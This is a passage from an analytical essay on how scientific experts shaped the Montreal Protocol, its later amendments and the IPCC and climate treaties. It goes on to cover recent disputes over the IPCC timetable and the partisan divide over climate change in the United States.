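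Governments therefore signed the protocol based on a laboratory reaction, rising measurements of CFCs in the air, and computer models. The models' forecasts depended heavily on how fast CFC use was assumed to grow. The projected health effects were 90 per cent greater with assumed growth of 2.5 per cent a year than with 1.2 per cent.

### A community in office

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers" who worked together across borders. The scientists included Rowland, Molina and Michael McElroy of Harvard. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, organised the main scientific assessments. Lee Thomas ran the EPA from 1985, and Richard Benedick of the State Department led the American delegation. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, headed UNEP in Nairobi.

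Several members of the expert community held the posts from which governments and the UN ran the negotiations, so they did not have to ask for access. The American position, which Benedick's office drafted, relied on studies of health effects by EPA staff. Tolba convened the talks and proposed compromise texts. In April 1987 UNEP brought together modellers from several countries, who found that their models gave similar results when run with the same emissions. Soon afterwards Tolba told delegates that scientific disagreement no longer justified delay.

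Several of the ozone experts were the officials in charge, whereas Bohr had two conversations with heads of government and Eisenhower's advisers served on a committee that a later president could abolish. This makes Haas's claim harder to test, since EPA officials may argue for regulating a pollutant simply because that is their job.

### What a 50 per cent cut could achieve

In 1986, EPA officials argued that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In a simplified example, a CFC lasts about 100 years, so sunlight destroys 1 per cent of the stock in the air each year. If factories and leaking equipment add 6 per cent a year, the stock grows by 5 per cent. To hold it steady, emissions must fall from 6 per cent of the stock to 1 per cent, a cut of about 83 per cent. These round figures are close to the real ones for CFC-12,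 the main refrigerant, in the mid-1980s.

| Cut in emissions | Change in the stock in the first year | Eventual stock, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5% | 6 times as large |
| 50% | +2% | 3 times as large |
| 83% | 0 | The same |
| 100% | −1% | Close to zero |

In November 1986 the United States proposed a freeze, followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The European Community wanted a cap on production, though West Germany favoured deep cuts. Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted them. A small committee of the past, present and next holders of the Community's rotating presidency first worked out the Community's position. After Britain left it in mid-1987, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full group.

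The Protocol of 16 September 1987 froze production and consumption of five CFCs at their 1986 levels from 1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. It also froze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and gave developing countries ten extra years. The 50 per cent figure was a compromise between a freeze and a near-total ban, not a scientific result, and a cut of that size would have slowed the rise in chlorine without stopping it.

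### The fight inside the Reagan administration

In the United States the dispute took place mostly inside the Republican Party. Thomas, Benedick and their strongest opponents all served a Republican president. In the spring of 1987 officials from the Interior Department, the White House budget office and the office of the president's science adviser tried to reopen the American position, questioning the science and the cost of controls. In May newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, had suggested that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream, and his proposal met with ridicule.

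The President's Council of Economic Advisers then compared the costs and benefits and found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even allowing for large uncertainties. This made it harder to present the treaty as a regulators' project, because an economic body with no stake in environmental regulation agreed with the EPA. In June Reagan approved a position close to Benedick's.

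Congress also pushed for cuts in CFCs. Senators Max Baucus, a Democrat, and John Chafee, a Republican, had introduced bills to require cuts at home whether or not other countries agreed, and Benedick told Chafee that the bills helped him in the talks. In early June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution supporting a strong treaty. It approved the Protocol in March 1988 by 83 to 0.

The bipartisan agreement did not last. In 1995 two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phaseout, and a House committee heard witnesses who disputed the science. The bills failed. By then industry had invested in substitutes. That October, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had worked on other ozone reactions.

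### Haas and his critics

Haas concludes that the community influenced the timing and strictness of the controls, above all by changing the positions of the United States and DuPont, which in turn changed the choice facing other governments and companies. He based this on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the State Department. The interviews took place from 1988 to 1990, after the treaty was signed, so hindsight may have affected them.

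In Britain, scientists had little access to policymaking until the government's own review group reported in 1987 and 1988. Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, then called for action, and in March 1989 her government hosted an international conference on faster cuts. This sequence fits Haas's theory, but the main British producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), was changing its position in the same period.

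Karen Litfin, whose objection to Haas appeared earlier, developed it in her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argues that agreement on the facts settled little, because each side used the same models to support a different policy. A European delegate could say that a freeze would cause only a small loss of ozone for decades, while an American could reply that chlorine would keep accumulating. In her account, the important people were "knowledge brokers", mainly officials who selected and translated the research. A good example is the 85 per cent figure, which could be calculated from emissions and lifetimes alone and so avoided the disputed forecasts of ozone loss. She also thinks the ozone hole made delegates more willing to act on incomplete evidence, although it was officially excluded from the negotiations.

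This is a serious objection to the idea that scientific consensus persuades by itself. It is a weaker objection to Haas's claim about who mattered, because he counts most of Litfin's brokers as members of the expert community.

Edward Parson gives more weight to scientific assessments. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) he points out that the basic theory had been available since 1974 but had not led to an international agreement. The early assessments were mostly national, and governments could cite the one that suited them. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA, UNEP and other bodies published a joint review by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. No other assessment had comparable standing, and the review drew attention to what would happen if CFC use kept growing.

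DuPont's behaviour supports Parson's account. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, tested what continued growth would do, using models and assumptions similar to those in the WMO review. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. Their managers accepted the conclusion that production should not rise above its current level, and the company announced its new position in September. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the ozone hole, which they call "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". Both accounts could be right, because the hole brought the press and the public back to the issue, while the assessment gave companies and officials numbers to plan with.

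### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont's economic interest shaped the treaty. CFCs had become a poor business because the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than ten years. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and need advanced chemistry, in which DuPont was strong. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were for sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator, which limited buyers' resistance to the higher price.

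DuPont also faced regulation at home. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA to make it act on its 1980 proposal, and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987. An international limit would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting coalition "the green and the greedy".

Industry interest explains why DuPont could accept controls, but it is a weaker explanation of how strict they became. In 1986 DuPont asked for a cap rather than a ban, and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the 10 the EPA wanted. The company had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s and had dropped them once regulation seemed unlikely. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated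 regions. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although its commercial position had not changed since 4 March.

The evidence best supports an explanation that combines expert influence with commercial interest. Experts made regulation likely and gave it a scientific basis, which changed what was profitable for DuPont. Without a company that could gain from substitutes, the same experts would probably have faced a united industry and won weaker limits. Sebenius's account of experts as part of a winning coalition fits this case well.

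### How the experts' influence lasted

Diplomats in Montreal expected the science to change, and they wrote that expectation into the treaty. It requires its members to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of reports from expert panels. There are now three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers damage to health, crops and ecosystems.
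- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers which substitutes work and what they cost.

Hundreds of scientists contribute to each scientific assessment. For the 2026 edition, authors wrote successive drafts, outside experts reviewed them in the spring, and the panel met in Geneva in July to agree on a summary, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. The panels describe what is known and what is possible, and leave policy choices to governments.

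The technology panel is more unusual, because many of its members are engineers from the companies that make or use the chemicals. Parson argues that this solved a problem that had hampered earlier regulation, when governments did not know how fast industry could change and companies had reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Inside a committee, an engineer who called a substitute impossible faced colleagues from other firms who might already be using it. Companies sent good people partly because they learned from the work where the market was heading. In 1989 the panel reported that industry could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, and a year later governments agreed to phase them out by then.

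Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees the same history as evidence of corporate power. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the companies' research determined what politicians thought feasible. DuPont alone spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Producers favoured "drop-in" chemicals that customers could use much as they had used CFCs. These were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone, though much less, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but warm the climate. Industry and officials largely ignored early warnings about both. In 1992 Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer produced a refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons, an option the chemical producers had not promoted.

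Falkner is right that industry set much of the agenda after 1987, and his argument gives a reason to be wary of letting companies define what is possible. But the parties later agreed to phase out HCFCs as well, against the wishes of some producers, so companies did not control the outcome.

The panels' reports matter much more because the Protocol's members can tighten controls without a new treaty. Once the Protocol covers a chemical, members can speed up the cuts by a decision called an adjustment. They seek consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can decide. An adjustment binds all members six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding new chemicals, however, requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

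| Meeting | CFCs in developed countries | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | Freeze on halons |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | Limits on two solvents; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | Limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Montreal, 2007 | Already phased out | Faster phaseout of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Limits on HFCs |

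Two rounds of adjustments turned a 50 per cent cut into a ban within five years. Baruch's plan of 1946 had asked governments to accept a complete system at the start, whereas the Montreal negotiators asked for a modest cut and a procedure for making it stricter.

### Trade measures and the Multilateral Fund

The procedure could work only if countries joined and stayed. The Protocol made staying out expensive by requiring members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of products containing them. If a government had refused to sign in order to attract CFC factories, those factories would have had few customers. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

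China and India still had reason to object. They expected millions of their citizens to buy their first refrigerators, and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of changing technology in developing countries. The first Bush administration had opposed it until shortly before the meeting, fearing a precedent for climate policy. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

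Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. UNEP, the World Bank and two other UN agencies carry out the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed to a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, $360 million of it new money. The fund and the trade measures came more from bargaining than from atmospheric science. They also gave poor countries and exporters a reason to stay in the protocol whether or not they believed the experts.

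### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all CFC production worldwide. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, a gas once used to make insulating foam. As in the example above, CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so without new emissions its concentration should fall at a predictable speed. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. This implied about 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year, although countries were reporting almost no production.

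The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and other evidence suggested eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

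Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal plants and promised more monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. The fall was large and came soon after the publicity, so exposure and enforcement probably caused it.

Scientists with independent measurements found the violation. The treaty's formal reporting had missed it because members count their own production and no international inspectors check it. Verification was much easier here than for the test ban in 1959, since a CFC mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades. But the scientists could locate the source only because two stations happened to lie downwind of it, and much of the world has no such station.

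There is now a similar puzzle about HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant and one of the strongest greenhouse gases under the treaty. The panels find more of it in the air than countries' reports account for. At their 2026 meeting, members encouraged one another to share measurements and asked the science panel for more analysis.

### The Kigali Amendment

The ozone treaty helped to create a climate problem, because HFCs replaced CFCs in many air conditioners and their effect on the climate grew with demand for cooling. In 2009 Guus Velders, David Fahey and colleagues calculated that by 2050 HFC emissions could be equivalent to 9 to 19 per cent of projected carbon dioxide emissions. The same network of experts was still at work more than 20 years after the treaty. The paper's co-authors included DuPont's Mack McFarland, who had worked on the company's assessment in 1986, and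 Stephen Andersen, a long-serving leader of the technology panel.

That year, small island states proposed controlling HFCs under the Protocol, although HFCs do not harm ozone. After seven years of negotiation, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent by the 2040s, with earlier dates for developed countries. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate from the 2022 scientific assessment that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

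Industry again had an interest in regulation. American chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs and supported the amendment. In December 2020, President Trump signed a law to cut HFCs, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. The law and the amendment had more bipartisan support than almost any other recent American climate measure.

### The ozone layer today

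According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases already released are still in the air. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since 2000 their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

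The ozone hole's size varies too much from year to year for a single year to be good evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds around the pole, which kept a large area cold enough for the chlorine reactions. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

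One threat to the ozone layer's recovery is that the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected that little would leak and that use would decline. Reported use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes, though governments had assumed 0.5 per cent. A study in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), estimates that these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

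The measurements that exposed the CFC-11 violation are also at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the network shrinks. In November the treaty's members discussed new stations in regions that have few, mainly in the Global South. They could not agree on how the host countries would run them, and adopted no decision.

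## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the climate treaties

In October 1985, five months after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific academies held a conference on greenhouse gases in Villach, Austria. Scientists who attended helped bring climate change to governments' attention, and a treaty followed within seven years.

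### Villach and Toronto

The participants came from 29 countries and attended as individuals, so they could write without their governments' approval. They warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. According to the International Science Council, they told planners that a stable climate was "no longer a good assumption" and asked scientists and policymakers to start examining policies together. Their main technical point was that other gases, including CFCs, could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide (CO₂), so serious warming would arrive decades sooner. Researchers had already published this finding. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, attributes the meeting's effect to its new emphasis on urgency and to a new kind of expert group.

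In 1986 the three sponsors created an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and each nominated two members. One was Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who later became the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A scientist's recollection published by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, suggests that the advisory group's main accomplishment was to provide "official auspices". The advisory group had little money and no government members, but its workshops brought together scientists and people who worked on policy. A 1990 report for the group proposed an upper limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, because the risk of grave damage to ecosystems was expected to rise rapidly beyond that point.

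The Canadian government hosted a larger conference in Toronto in June 1988, which Warrilow (2017) describes as the first ministerial-level meeting on climate change. More than 300 scientists, officials and politicians attended. Their non-binding statement compared the possible consequences of climate change to those of nuclear war and called for a 20 per cent cut in CO₂ emissions from 1988 levels by 2005.

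The scientists' own work only partly explains why climate change reached governments in 1988. Allan (2014), a literature review, credits a small group of scientists around Bolin with publicising the problem, but also cites that summer's heat wave and drought in North America and alarm about the ozone hole. This fits Cross's view of crises, since the drought drew attention to experts who had been preparing their case for three years.

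### A panel that governments control

Governments replaced the advisory group as their main source of advice with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the WMO and UNEP set up in 1988 and whose members are governments. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, the Reagan administration feared that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those in Toronto. It also did not want the WMO or another UN body to control the assessment. American agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was, but all of them could accept an official review.

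Control was therefore one motive for the panel's design, and Allan quotes the judgement that governments wanted to "reassert governmental control" over the science. Another was to gain the trust of developing countries. Few of them had the scientists to check the claims of a small, mostly Western group, and they had more reason to trust a body in which they had a seat.

### How the panel writes a report

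The panel assesses what other scientists have published, roughly every six or seven years, and does no research of its own. One working group covers the physical science, another impacts and adaptation, and a third mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions.

According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate change assessments*, an outside review of the panel's procedures, representatives of 194 governments agree on the scope of an assessment and elect its scientific leaders. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists choose among the nominees, aiming for a balance of expertise and regions. The authors are unpaid. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 of them assessed about 14,000 publications.

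Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 report drew about 78,000 comments. Errors still get through. The 2007 report on impacts repeated a claim from a campaign group's publication that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, although a reviewer had questioned it. The panel withdrew the claim in 2010.

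Authors must also use fixed terms to state how sure they are. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. When authors can estimate a probability, they use a scale on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "extremely likely" at least 95. The terms let readers follow the panel's central finding from one report to the next.

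| Report | Finding on human influence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more | Not given |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence | Not given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | At least 66% |
| 2007 | They very likely did | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely the main cause | At least 95% |
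| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the climate | Stated as fact |

In the last step, approval, government delegates meet the authors for about a week and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until no government objects. Authors can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments can therefore keep a well-supported statement out of the summary, but they are not supposed to be able to put an unsupported one in. They accept the full report, often more than a thousand pages long, without line-by-line editing.

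### One word in Madrid

The best-known change at approval was to the 1995 sentence in the table. Several research teams had compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns models predicted for each possible cause. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, for example, while greenhouse gases warm the air near the ground and cool the stratosphere. The observations increasingly matched the pattern for human causes.

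When delegates met in Madrid in November 1995, the draft summary referred to an "appreciable" human influence on global climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, argued that the evidence was too uncertain to support that word. Delegates tried many other adjectives before Bolin suggested "discernible", which everyone accepted.

A discernible influence is large enough to detect but not necessarily large enough to matter, as an appreciable one is. The new sentence therefore made a weaker claim about the size of the effect, which the evidence of 1995 had not settled. It still included the new finding that scientists had probably detected a human effect. Governments that had wanted to avoid that conclusion had now endorsed it.

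### What approval buys and costs

A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily dispute it in treaty talks. The administration of George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, yet in 2007 its delegates approved a summary that called the warming unequivocal and very likely the result of greenhouse gases. An independent group could have reached the same conclusion earlier, but it could not have obtained the administration's approval.

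In 2014 several governments objected to charts that sorted countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, because the categories might affect which countries had to cut emissions. The charts stayed in the longer report on mitigation but were dropped from its summary, which is what politicians and journalists mostly read.

Approval also takes a long time. The final session of the sixth assessment, in March 2023, overran by two days, and some small delegations had to leave before the end. The physical science reports of 2013 and 2021 came out eight years apart. The ozone panels report about twice as often, and governments do not edit their findings. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, consider this direct advice part of the reason the ozone treaty succeeded. Andersen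 helped to lead one of the panels, so this is partly an insider's judgment.

### The climate treaties

The panel finished its first report in August 1990, and that December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. More than 150 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its objective is to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous" human interference with the climate, though it does not define that level. Industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had refused a binding target, and the convention included nothing like the 20 per cent cut proposed in Toronto.

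The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set binding targets. Ministers had called for such targets in July 1996, citing the panel's second report, and the American delegation dropped its opposition at the same meeting. But countries set the size of the cuts by bargaining. The European Union proposed a 15 per cent cut and the United States proposed none, and they settled on about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 for industrialised countries as a group. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The countries that stayed in met their joint target, partly because heavy industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc.

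Experts had more effect on the goals of the Paris Agreement of 2015, which commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The 2°C figure came from the advisory group's report and other expert proposals, and entered European policy in the 1990s and UN decisions by 2010. The panel never recommended it, because its rules forbid it to prescribe policy. Between 2013 and 2015 governments questioned panel authors and other scientists in a formal dialogue, whose final report advised treating 2°C as a line to defend and preferring less warming. This gave scientific backing to small island states, which had already demanded 1.5°C because rising seas threaten their territory.

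The agreement also calls for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century. This goal rests on a finding in the panel's 2013 report that warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO₂ ever emitted. By the panel's current central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, so a year's emissions of 43 billion tonnes add about 0.02°C. Warming from CO₂ stops only when net emissions reach zero, though cutting them by 20 or 50 per cent would slow it.

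In Paris, governments asked the panel to report on 1.5°C, so the goal came before the assessment. The report, published in October 2018, found that holding to 1.5°C without much overshoot would require CO₂ emissions to fall about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. It projected that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would decline at 1.5°C and almost all of them at 2°C. At the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a proposal to "welcome" the report. But net zero by 2050 became the clearest case of a panel finding becoming a policy goal. Britain wrote it into law in June 2019 and many others followed. According to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, net-zero pledges now cover about 70 per cent of global emissions.

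The panel's effect on emissions is much harder to find. Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015, or roughly 50 per cent in total. Since 2016 growth has averaged 0.8 per cent a year. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries explain much of the slowdown. China has led their deployment, partly because it wanted to dominate these industries and import less oil. Climate goals helped create the early subsidised markets that made the equipment cheap, so experts probably contributed indirectly.

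### Haas's explanation and a defence of the panel

Some scholars see the panel as a triumph for an epistemic community, but Haas disagrees. According to Hannah Hughes, who studies the role of governments in the panel, he doubts that his model of epistemic communities applies to it and thinks its intergovernmental form stifles the community. In a 2004 article, he argued that scientists influence governments most when they develop their findings independently of politics and then deliver them through channels that governments trust. On this view, the ozone scientists succeeded partly because they stayed independent of politics.

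The period before 1988 partly tests whether independence makes experts influential. The experts at Villach and Toronto were as independent as Haas recommends, and they obtained a prominent target of cutting world CO₂ emissions by a fifth by 2005. A few governments adopted similar targets, but by 2005 world emissions had risen by roughly a third. Independence may have made the experts bolder without making governments more willing to pay for emissions cuts.

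Haas is probably right that government control made the IPCC more cautious, but the differences between ozone depletion and climate change better explain why the climate treaties achieved less than the Montreal Protocol. DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs, but fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and some national budgets depend on selling them, so a more independent panel would have faced the same opponents. The Kyoto Protocol also had no trade measures like Montreal's.

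Defenders of the panel can point to the goals it shaped and to projections of warming under current policies, which have fallen by about 1°C since 2015. Anne Olhoff, who edits UNEP's annual review of emissions, says governments are "in a far better position" to act than they were a decade ago. However, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of that year's lower projections to changes in method. The panel has also kept nearly every government committed to one account of the science for more than 30 years, including governments that refused to act on it. That is an achievement, but the panel's influence on beliefs is far easier to show than its influence on emissions.

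### American withdrawal

The panel has never faced as much resistance from its own members as it does now. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. On 7 January, President Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the panel and the 1992 climate convention, according to WRI's *Statement* (2026). Withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the UN's formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). A later president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement.

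American officials had already stopped taking part. In February 2025 the administration kept Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the working group on mitigation, from attending a panel meeting in Hangzhou, and it ended the contract for her group's support staff. The United States now has no say in approving the panel's reports, though its wish for government control helped to create the panel. American scientists can still serve as authors because universities and scientific societies nominate them.

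### The dispute over the next assessment

The remaining governments cannot agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of collective progress every five years, and the next one ends at the climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that a slower schedule would allow wider participation, ease governments' review burden and give researchers time to fill gaps in the literature.

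In October 2026, delegates met in Addis Ababa and narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes them.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

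The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even the fastest options would deliver only one report before then, and the other reports would arrive in time only for the political phase. That somewhat weakens the case for speed, but governments decide what to do during the political phase.

The meeting ended without a decision, the sixth failure in a row. Governments do not normally negotiate the timetable, as Climate Analytics (2025) points out. Saudi Arabia and Russia have an obvious interest in keeping a report on cutting emissions out of a summit on the same subject. Kenya does not export oil on that scale, and its concern about workload is plausible, so the coalition's members probably have different motives.

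The dispute then spread to the budget. Some governments opposed budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable, and without an agreed budget the panel's secretariat is not allowed to spend even the funds it has. In early December an online session adopted a partial budget for 2027, which the chairman, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. More than 30 African governments had warned that poor internet and electricity supplies would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten had managed to. Delegates put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the full set of reports will probably miss the stocktake.

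The panel's consensus rule commits reluctant governments to its findings, but it also lets a few of them hold up the work, which helps explain the deadlock.

### Emissions against the agreed goals

Emissions of CO₂ from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Solar and wind power grew quickly, but the war with Iran also cut oil use, so the fall may not last. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring total CO₂ emissions to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2025. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, or about three and a half years of emissions at this rate.

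UNEP's researchers now consider a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers their October report, the lowest possible peak is 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, followed by a slow return to 1.5°C. That path needs emissions to fall 18 per cent from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If governments kept all their pledges, emissions would fall 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Seth Borenstein of the Associated Press (2026) reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that warming is projected to reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C on their current path. Both figures exceed the 2°C upper limit that the advisory group's report proposed in 1990.

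## Climate science and party politics in the United States

President Trump, a Republican, withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement twice, but climate change did not divide the parties this way in 1988. That June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was a real trend. In August George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

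### From a unanimous Senate to party-line votes

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set limits for developed countries without setting them for developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

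The vote shows that both parties worried about cost and competition from countries such as China, not that either party rejected the science. Some senators who voted for the resolution, including John Kerry, wanted a climate treaty that covered more countries.

Republicans continued to propose climate laws for another decade. In 2003 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43. McCain still supported cap-and-trade when he ran for president in 2008. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, with no Republican votes.

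Voters in the two parties also moved apart. In the late 1990s, nearly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By March 2026, 82 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans thought so, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The table combines figures from Gallup and the Pew Research Center.

| Survey question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
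|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Humans are the main cause (Gallup) | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Worry "a great deal" (Gallup) | 2009–2016 average | 49% | 15% | 34 points |
| Worry "a great deal" (Gallup) | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 points |
| Humans are the main cause (Pew) | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 points |
| Government should do more (Pew) | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

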